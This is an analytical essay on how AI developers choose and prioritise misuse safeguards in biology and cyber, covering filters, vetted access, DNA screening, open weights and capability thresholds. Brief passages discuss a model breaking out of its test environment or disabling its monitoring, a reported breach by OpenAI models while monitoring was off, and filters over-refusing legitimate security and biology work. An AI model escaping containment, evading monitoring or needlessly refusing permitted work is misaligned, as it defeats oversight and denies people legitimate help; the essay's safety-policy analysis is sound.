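A developer that hasn't established whether biology or cyber poses the larger risk can often still decide which safeguard to build next, because the choice depends on how much harm each safeguard prevents for its cost. Suppose risk X has an expected harm of 50 points a year, and the best available safeguard would remove 5% of it. Risk Y has an expected harm of 10 points a year, and its best safeguard would remove 60%. If the two safeguards cost the same, the developer should build Y's first, because it would prevent 6 points of harm a year, compared with 2.5 for X's.

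This choice would stay the same even if the estimates had fairly large errors. X's expected harm would have to be 120 points, 2.4 times the estimate, for its safeguard to prevent as much harm as Y's. But the choice changes once Y's safeguard is in place. Only 4 points of expected harm from Y remain, so another safeguard that removed 60% of that would prevent 2.4 points, slightly less than X's safeguard would. A safeguard's marginal benefit is the harm it would prevent given the safeguards already in place.

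A filter inside a model can prevent only the harm that the model would otherwise add. In the invented estimates for the eight-person developer, biology's expected harm was 100 points without the model and 110 with it, so even a perfect biology filter would prevent only 10 points. The cyber figures were 60 and 90, so a perfect cyber filter would prevent 30. An analyst who multiplied the biology filter's success rate by all 110 points would overstate its benefit elevenfold.

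### What safeguards cost in each domain

The main drawback of cyber safeguards is that they block legitimate security work, because someone paid to test a company's network asks many of the same questions as someone trying to rob the company. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work", and Axios reports in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders meet high refusal rates across the leading models.

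An analyst can score the harm from slower security work in the same points as the misuse prevented, because a flaw that a defender fails to find leaves somebody open to attack. If the cyber filter prevents 12 points of misuse but slows security work enough to allow 4 points of other harm, its net benefit is 8 points. The harm from slower security work is hard to estimate. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps told OpenAI that a less restricted model had solved problems in less than a day that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and part of the gain came from the newer model's greater skill, so his experience doesn't show how much work the filters block.

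The main drawback of safeguards in biology is that they can delay or prevent medical research. Anthropic keeps protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). In the same week in August, the company announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a drug that a blocked researcher never found, so this loss is easy to leave out when choosing safeguards.

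Overly broad restrictions can disrupt legitimate research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* describes a US executive order on risky research that does not define its terms. Some scientists have dropped promising work or taken it abroad, and others write vague grant proposals to avoid review. An AI model's filter that blocks too much biology could similarly lead researchers to disguise legitimate requests, which would make malicious ones harder to spot.

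The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists other drawbacks of biology safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data can also remove knowledge that helps with vaccines. Classifiers slow down every answer, and identity checks raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. One experimental proposal is to give suspected attackers subtly worse answers, which could badly mislead a scientist suspected by mistake.

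When attackers are rare, a filter raises more false alarms for each malicious request it catches. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, and each domain receives a million requests a day.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 10 | 1,000 |
| Malicious requests caught | 9 | 900 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
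| Share of flagged requests that are malicious | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 12 |

The two filters are equally accurate, but the biology filter inconveniences about 1,100 honest users for each malicious request it catches, compared with 11 for the cyber filter. It may still be the better safeguard if each of the 9 malicious requests it catches could lead to far more harm. Human reviewers could clear the false alarms, but at five minutes per flag, the biology flags alone would take about 100 people working full time, so the developer with eight people would have to rely on the filter alone.

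The safeguards a team chooses also have to fit within its staff time. Eight people working for three weeks provide 24 person-weeks. Suppose the biology filter prevents 5 points of harm and takes 8 person-weeks, while the cyber filter prevents 12 and takes 20. The biology filter prevents slightly more harm per person-week (0.63 points against 0.60), but the team can't finish both because together they take 28 person-weeks. If a half-built filter is useless and the team has nothing else to build, it should choose the cyber filter, which prevents more than twice as much harm. Cox's warning about funding projects in priority order applies here too.

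Delaying a release makes all the model's users wait, including defenders, but the analyst should count that delay only once. If the developer is already waiting three weeks for a cyber filter, biology work that a contractor finishes in the same three weeks adds no delay.

### Vetted access

Developers can block less legitimate work by giving approved users a less restricted model and keeping the safeguards for everyone else. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through a programme called Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models without the outer filters on security requests, and Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained for security work. In an internal test, OpenAI measured how often each version responded to advanced security requests, such as how to get past a login or chain several flaws together.

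| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's own training leads it to refuse them. A security team that needs this kind of help therefore needs access to Daybreak Red. Sol left 98.5% of the requests undone, but OpenAI chose requests that would be dangerous from the wrong person, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate. The test also doesn't cover everyday work such as reviewing code, for which OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue.

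Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and declare that their work is authorised. Since September 1, individual account holders have also needed a hardware security key. By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, which it wants water utilities, local governments, small banks and similar groups to use within six months. It later promised to approve every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue.

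In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, at first only for business customers in the United States. To get access, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

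OpenAI extended access to academic laboratories in October (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). A laboratory that passes the checks can get up to 30 free seats for up to a year, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). The newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, refuses far fewer dangerous questions than the general-purpose model with the same weights, so its safety depends more on who gets access.

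Anthropic started a cybersecurity coalition called Project Glasswing shortly before OpenAI introduced Daybreak in May, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Organisations can also apply for Anthropic's less restricted Mythos models.

The number of approvals alone doesn't show whether vetting is worthwhile. If two thousand organisations have been approved, nearly every serious defender might have access, or ten times as many might still be waiting. An analyst would want to know how many honest applicants each programme turns away, how long approval takes, and how many approved accounts criminals have created or stolen. With those numbers, the analyst could compare strict programmes with looser ones, and cyber programmes with biology programmes.

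### Safeguards that work together or fail together

Choosing the best safeguard separately for each domain can miss one that works in several. Account monitoring can work in several because the behaviour it looks for over time, such as opening dozens of accounts under false names, may be preparation for fraud, a break-in or something worse. Suppose monitoring would prevent 4 points of harm in biology and 9 in cyber, while a biology-only filter would prevent 5 and a cyber-only filter 12. Monitoring comes second in both domains, but it prevents 13 points in total, more than either filter, so at equal cost it should come first.

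Adding monitoring also changes how much extra harm the filters prevent. If monitoring catches the same careless criminals as the cyber filter, the filter would add only 3 points to monitoring's 9. If the two catch entirely different people, the filter would still add its full 12. The developer can measure the overlap by running both on the same past requests and counting how many attackers only the filter catches.

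One weakness in a shared safeguard can expose several domains. Suppose biology and cyber have separate identity checks, and each independently misses 1% of false applications. One false applicant in 10,000 would get past both, compared with one in 100 if the domains shared a single check. Sharing may leave the expected harm within each domain unchanged, but it makes high harm in both at the same time more likely. An advantage of sharing is that the developer has only one check to repair.

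Some warning signs appear only when several companies combine their records. An attacker might question different AI models and buy materials from separate suppliers, so that each company sees only ambiguous activity. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of RAND research, argues that spotting the whole pattern requires a central system for sharing information, which no company can provide alone. One developer's monitoring may therefore not seem worth funding until others join. Such a system would also reduce privacy. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even a single company will find it hard to define suspicious behaviour without flagging harmless research.

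Loosening one safeguard can strengthen another. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme gives vetted developers and government partners access to GPT-Rosalind. Two early participants, SecureDNA and Fourth Eon, use it for screening DNA orders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Excluding them would slightly reduce the chance of misuse but could leave the screening weaker.

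### When attackers go elsewhere

A safeguard can block one route to an attack but lead the attacker to use another. If it cuts harm in one domain by 30 points but a third of that harm moves elsewhere, the net benefit is 20 points. A safeguard that cuts harm by only 24 points would be better if no more than a tenth moved, since the net benefit would be at least 21.6. The developer might still record the full 30 points for the first safeguard, because its own model's share of the harm has fallen by that much, but a regulator should count 20.

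How much harm a safeguard prevents depends on what the attackers it stops can still do, not only on how many of them find an alternative. If a ransomware gang switches to another company's equally capable model, it can do just as much harm. If someone gives up on a pathogen and builds a conventional bomb, most of the possible deaths are prevented. A biology safeguard can therefore be worth having even if everyone it stops turns to another weapon, but it is worth much less if they can turn to another model.

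*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that protection is uneven across companies and harm domains, so people stopped by one model could look for another that helps them. The researchers did not measure how many people do this. The users who hid their countries from Anthropic while asking Claude for help with pathogens or toxins show that some people try to get around barriers, but not that they switch to other models.

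After one company tightens a safeguard, companies could compare their records to see whether users moved elsewhere. Suppose a developer strengthens its cyber filter, and suspicious cyber requests at other companies then rise from 1,000 to 1,300 a week. If suspicious requests in domains where no safeguards changed rose by 10%, about 100 of the extra 300 probably reflect general growth. The other 200 may have come from the first developer's users. This count would underestimate the movement because it would miss anyone who started running a model on their own computer.

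### Safeguards outside the model

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy of nine measures for preventing biological attacks that use AI. Much of it concerns what happens outside the model.

| Aim | Measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Vetted access, safeguards for open models |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Screening products and customers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring model use, sharing warning signs |
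| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, tracing the attacker, rapid response |

The measures on materials and deterrence can work even if the attacker never used AI, so they can reduce the baseline harm as well as the harm a model adds. In the invented estimates, biology's expected harm with the model is 110 points. If better DNA screening prevented a tenth of that, it would prevent 11 points of harm, more than a perfect filter on the model could.

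Which safeguards work depends on the attacker. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), lead author Steph Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow down a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. A state might be deterred if it expected an attack to be detected quickly and traced back to it. An analyst who expects most of the harm to come from lone attackers should therefore value filters and screening more than one who worries mainly about states.

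RAND's strategy is not enough to decide how much to spend on each measure. It focuses on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, as Guerra explains in a RAND podcast (2026), so its priorities may be wrong for smaller attacks. Some measures will take years to build, and several are much less effective if the United States acts alone. A filter that prevents less harm but is ready next month may be the better choice for now.

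DNA screening is the best-known outside safeguard in biology. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" because almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on it. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening remains uneven worldwide and that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

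DNA suppliers that don't screen orders matter more than their market share suggests. If suppliers with 80% of sales screen every order, screening might stop most careless buyers, but a careful attacker will go to one of the other suppliers. Extending screening to those suppliers could then prevent more harm than improving it at the ones that already screen. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* recommends making screening mandatory and adopting the same rules across countries, partly for this reason. In the United States, executive orders from both Biden and Trump tied federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screen.

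Software patching plays a similar role in cyber, because repairing a flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, whichever model they use. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed the one that let an attacker in. The model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. Repairing 400 flaws would take one engineer more than three working years at an assumed two days each, so additional money may do more good if spent on repairs than on another search.

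An analyst can also rank safeguards directly. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) does this for AI and biology, considering each action's feasibility and likely impact. Its recommendations include filters for biological design tools, rewards for people who report safety flaws, better disease surveillance and stricter enforcement of existing controls on materials. That list is more useful to someone allocating a budget than a finding that biology ranks second or third among AI risks, although it doesn't show whether the same money would do more good in cybersecurity.

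### Why open weights change the choice

Once people can download a model's weights, its developer can no longer monitor their accounts, check their identity or update a filter they have removed. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of the leading models. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", she says in RAND's interview. People can also get around a closed model's safeguards, but its developer can respond when they do.

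A developer who plans to release weights therefore has to act before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though this makes the model somewhat less useful for legitimate biology. It can also try to remove particular knowledge after training, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that others may be able to restore it with modest effort. Or it can keep the model on its own servers, which prevents more misuse but also takes the most away from legitimate users, because researchers could not inspect and change the model and organisations could not run it without depending on another company.

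Mistakes are also harder to correct when a model's weights can be downloaded. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is far more dangerous than the tests suggest. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can release it, watch for signs of trouble and tighten the safeguards within days. It can't recall downloaded copies, so waiting for a laboratory trial is more valuable before releasing the weights. This reason for caution is separate from the larger release multiplier that Anterola and colleagues assume for open weights.

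Other companies' open models also reduce what a closed model's filter can achieve. If half the harm that the cyber filter prevents would happen anyway through a comparable open model, the filter's benefit falls from 12 points to 6. The filter may still stop novices who can't set up such a model. Open models don't reduce the value of patching or DNA screening, so a government that expects capable open models to spread should put more of its money into those two safeguards.

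### Where a ranking by size still helps

Ranking domains by expected harm can save evaluation time, because no safeguard can prevent more harm than its domain contains. If a domain's expected harm is at most 2 points, and the team already has a safeguard for another domain that would prevent 6 points at the same cost, the team doesn't need to study the smaller domain further. A safeguard inside the model can prevent at most the harm the model adds. A rough ranking is enough for this if the analyst uses a high estimate for any domain with poor data.

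Comparing the ranking with current spending can also reveal neglected domains. Suppose fraud ranks third with 30 points but has no staff, while cyber has five people and biology three. The first simple safeguard against fraud might prevent more harm than a sixth person working on cyber, since the developer has probably already taken the cheapest steps in cyber. The mismatch gives the team a reason to check, though fraud may turn out to be hard for a developer to prevent.

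The analyst can also use estimates of a harm's size to identify where better data would change a decision. In the earlier example of X and Y, suppose there is an 80% chance that X's expected harm is 50 points and a 20% chance that it is 300. X's safeguard would prevent 2.5 points in the first case and 15 in the second, or 5 on average. Y's safeguard would prevent 6, so without more data the developer should choose Y's safeguard.

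A study that revealed X's true size would let the developer switch to X when it is 300 and stay with Y otherwise. The average harm prevented would be:

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 points

The study is therefore worth 1.8 points, and the developer should do it if the same money and time would prevent less harm than that elsewhere. If X could be anywhere between 20 and 100 points, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because Y's safeguard would be the better choice throughout that range. It might then be better to test X's safeguard, which would match Y's if it removed 12% of the harm instead of 5%.

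## Setting safeguards by separate thresholds instead of a ranking

To decide whether a model needs safeguards, most leading developers set a separate capability threshold for each harm domain instead of ranking the domains. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer commits to added safeguards. A model that reaches the biology threshold must have the biology safeguards, regardless of its cyber test results.

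OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safeguards by separate thresholds for each domain. A model at the High level in biology or cyber must have safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. GPT-6.2 Astra is at Critical for cyber and High for biology, so OpenAI has to meet both sets of requirements.

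Suppose the developer with eight people has similar rules, and its new model crosses the thresholds in both domains. The two filters take 28 person-weeks together, so the team needs three and a half weeks to build both. The developer doesn't postpone either filter, but delays the release by half a week. Nobody has to decide how many dollars a death is worth, or whether a rare epidemic outweighs frequent fraud.

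### Choosing which domains get a threshold

Comparison returns when a developer decides which domains to cover. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the company's severity line, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
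4. Net new: without the most advanced AI, attackers could not cause the same outcome at that scale or cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The three tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Unless AI made it much larger or cheaper, ordinary email fraud would fail the "net new" test because criminals were already committing it in 2021.

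The criteria don't pick out the domains with the most expected harm. Nuclear weapons could kill more people than almost any cyberattack, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that attackers face large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material. OpenAI also ranks risks within these groups, putting biological tests ahead of chemical ones and nuclear research ahead of radiological, because it expects biological and nuclear harm to be more severe.

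Persuasion was a tracked category in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version removed it and did not make it a research category either. OpenAI said that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that the risks don't fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways the company will deal with persuasion: restricting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigating covert influence operations.

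Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI should have kept tracking persuasion. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of it, but doesn't think this excuses the company from tracking it. He also asked OpenAI's o3 to assess the company's argument. Its response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category, though a chatbot's opinion adds little weight. Mowshowitz's point about society is sound, because biology also needs measures that no AI company can take alone, such as DNA screening, and OpenAI still tracks it. OpenAI's framework also commits the company to supporting pandemic preparedness if a model reaches Critical in biology.

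OpenAI's other reason is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how the company measures harm. Election manipulation can fall below a severity threshold based only on casualties and financial losses. An analyst who also counted damage to democracy could reach the opposite decision from the same evidence.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm reasonably likely to result. The two companies have access to much the same research but disagree about whether manipulation should have a threshold.

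### The thresholds in biology and cyber

| Developer | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and runs new kinds of attack given only a goal |
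| Anthropic | Separate levels for known and novel weapons | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, when the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September, and in late October Help Net Security was still describing GPT-6.1 Terra's rating using the 2025 version.

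According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that models able to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks might need a threshold, but that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Anthropic dropped the category from the February 2026 version without specifying either. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the latest version of the policy took effect on July 8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists five changes to the policy since the previous report, none of which is a cyber threshold.

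Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026. Flynn and colleagues report that version 3.1 adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains, which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. These levels could reduce a common problem with thresholds, which is that a model just below one may get far fewer safeguards than a model just above it.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm a model adds, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets would reach OpenAI's High level, but it might not add enough expected harm to cross Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues still think the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger and could share a common minimum. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical cyber level at either of the other companies.

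### Whether "High" means the same risk in both domains

OpenAI defines High the same way for all its categories, as a capability that significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. The definition sets a minimum severity for the harm but no maximum, and it doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be.

Suppose a model is rated High in two domains. In the first, it adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people, or 50 expected deaths a year. In the second, it adds a 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million, or 20,000 expected deaths a year. Both risks fit the definition of High, though the second is 400 times the first in expected deaths.

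The High thresholds also measure different abilities. A model reaches High in biology by helping a novice, and in cyber by automating work that skilled attackers would otherwise do.

Even the amount of protection required doesn't show how large the misuse risk is. In addition to safeguards against misuse, a model rated High in cyber needs safeguards against its own unwanted actions before OpenAI can use it internally on a large scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, points out that no other category triggers this requirement. OpenAI's reason is that a model with strong hacking skills might break out of its test environment or disable its monitoring.

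### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered the company's cyber safeguards, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did slightly better on AISI's 32-step network attack, crossed no formal cyber threshold because Anthropic had none.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it restricted Mythos Preview to members of its cybersecurity coalition, Project Glasswing. This was a tighter release condition than that of OpenAI, which has a cyber threshold and released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards.

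The restricted release also helped defenders. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Nobody knows how many of these flaws criminals would otherwise have found.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised test attacks, and Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic and the US government together review each applicant for the highest level.

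Anthropic tested how much these levels matter by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

These are substantial safeguards for a domain in which Anthropic has no formal threshold. But outsiders could not have predicted them from its policy and can't tell what evidence would lead the company to tighten or remove them. A threshold gives employees, customers and regulators a standard to hold a developer to, even if the developer would have acted without one.

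Anthropic also acts early in biology. In September, it said its older models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. It could no longer say the same of its newest models, so it restricted a wide range of biological research that could also serve weapons development. In November, it still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

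### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets the maximum probability and size of harm that people will accept. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using both. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage.

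"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to limit, but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a more direct part. The paper also argues that regulators are ultimately the right people to set risk thresholds.

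A single risk threshold could lead to different capability thresholds across domains. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 100 expected deaths a year in each domain, and the model changes only attackers' success rate.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 5 | 1,000 |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 1 |
| Largest acceptable rise in the success rate | 0.2 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

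The developer would look for test results that indicate a rise of that size and make them its capability thresholds. The two thresholds would represent the same added risk, unlike OpenAI's High thresholds. But a laboratory trial with 153 novices, like the one by Hong and colleagues, could not detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points, so the biology threshold would have to depend on indirect evidence and on guesses about how many people would attempt an attack.

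Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out this proposal using the companies' existing thresholds. They want a common minimum, measured in a shared way, that outsiders can audit and any company can exceed. They translate each company's wording into expected harm per year, and describe their numbers as illustrations that do not determine release decisions. They produced an estimate only for cyber.

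Their cyber estimate shows what a risk threshold could add to the April case. They put the harm from Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year through a public interface and $0.32 billion a year with vetted users. If a regulator set the limit at $1 billion a year, only a public release would exceed it, although the model's capability is the same in both cases. This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but only if vetting works about as well as assumed in the estimate.

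### The EU code's risk tiers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Because the code fixes this list, a signatory can't use its own criteria to drop a domain.

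OpenAI therefore addressed manipulation in its documents again a year after it stopped tracking persuasion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers influence operations and election interference but has no worked-out tiers for them. OpenAI believes that monitoring a model after release may address such risks better than testing it beforehand.

Under the code, signatories define tiers of model capability for each risk, and they may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. OpenAI has three tiers for cyber risks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In biology and cyber, the wording of Tier 2 closely follows that of the High threshold, and the wording of Tier 3 closely follows that of the Critical threshold. GPT-6 Astra met the Critical wording for cyber in September. The scale that OpenAI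 published in May has no higher tier, so the company would need to add a fourth to satisfy the code.

The code also allows a signatory to compare a new model with an older one that it has good reason to consider safe. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it creates no materially different risk scenarios, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no other known difference likely to increase the risk. The signatory then does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

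This comparison is always within one domain. If a new model writes better exploits but is no better at virology than its predecessor, it might qualify as similarly safe for biology, while its cyber risk would need a full evaluation. That could save a small team weeks of work. Relying on this comparison also gives the team a reason to avoid saturated benchmarks, because two models that both score 93% may look equally safe even if one is much more capable.

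### Vague wording, limited resources and combined risk

Critics say words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably hardened" leave too much room for judgement, and the case of GPT-6 Astra supports them. To reach Critical, a model has to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or run new kinds of attack on protected targets. The expert tests OpenAI described covered a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI decided this was enough, but another company could have read the same words and disagreed.

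A precise threshold is not necessarily better than a vague one. If a developer set its biology threshold at 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, everyone would know when a model crossed it, but the test covers only one stage of an attack. A vague threshold can work reasonably well if the developer treats a model that might have crossed it as though it had. On August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools, without waiting for the formal decision on September 1.

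That caution helps only if the developer realises there is something to doubt. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's new monitoring system was not running on them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had underestimated what the models could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Some basic monitoring should therefore apply to every capable model, even one that has crossed no threshold.

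Separate thresholds also don't determine what a developer should do first when it can't do everything. The usual answer is to delay the release until all the required safeguards are ready, which works for the developer with eight people if it can wait half a week. Delaying a release doesn't help with a model that is already public, or with a government that has to divide a fixed budget.

A company that pauses work still has to decide what to restart first. In August, OpenAI paused many research tasks until it could move them to more secure computers, and it moved safety and alignment work first. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, although this share varies widely. A developer with less computing power than OpenAI might have to choose which models or tasks to monitor, and its thresholds would not settle that choice if several had crossed them.

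Competition can also lead developers to relax the safeguards that thresholds require. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards in a domain if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards would have to remain stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but they don't prevent a series of small reductions, each of which seems harmless when someone else has already released a similar model.

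Several risks can add up to a serious danger even if each one stays below its threshold. Suppose society would accept 100 added deaths a year from a model, and a developer sets the threshold in each of three domains at 100. A model that adds 90 expected deaths a year in biology, 80 in cyber and 60 through manipulation crosses no threshold, but the total of 230 is more than twice what society would accept. The harms may also make each other worse, for instance if a cyberattack shuts down hospitals during a deliberate outbreak.

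OpenAI's framework describes one such connection, in which a model that can hack and work alone for long periods could get past the safeguards that contain every other risk. Its requirement for extra protection at High in cyber partly addresses this, but not the sum of smaller risks. To control that sum, the developer would need an overall limit and a way to divide it among the domains. Giving each of the three domains a third of the 100 deaths would be simple, but it could require very expensive safeguards in one domain while leaving cheap ones unused in another. To divide the limit more sensibly, the developer would still have to compare the domains.
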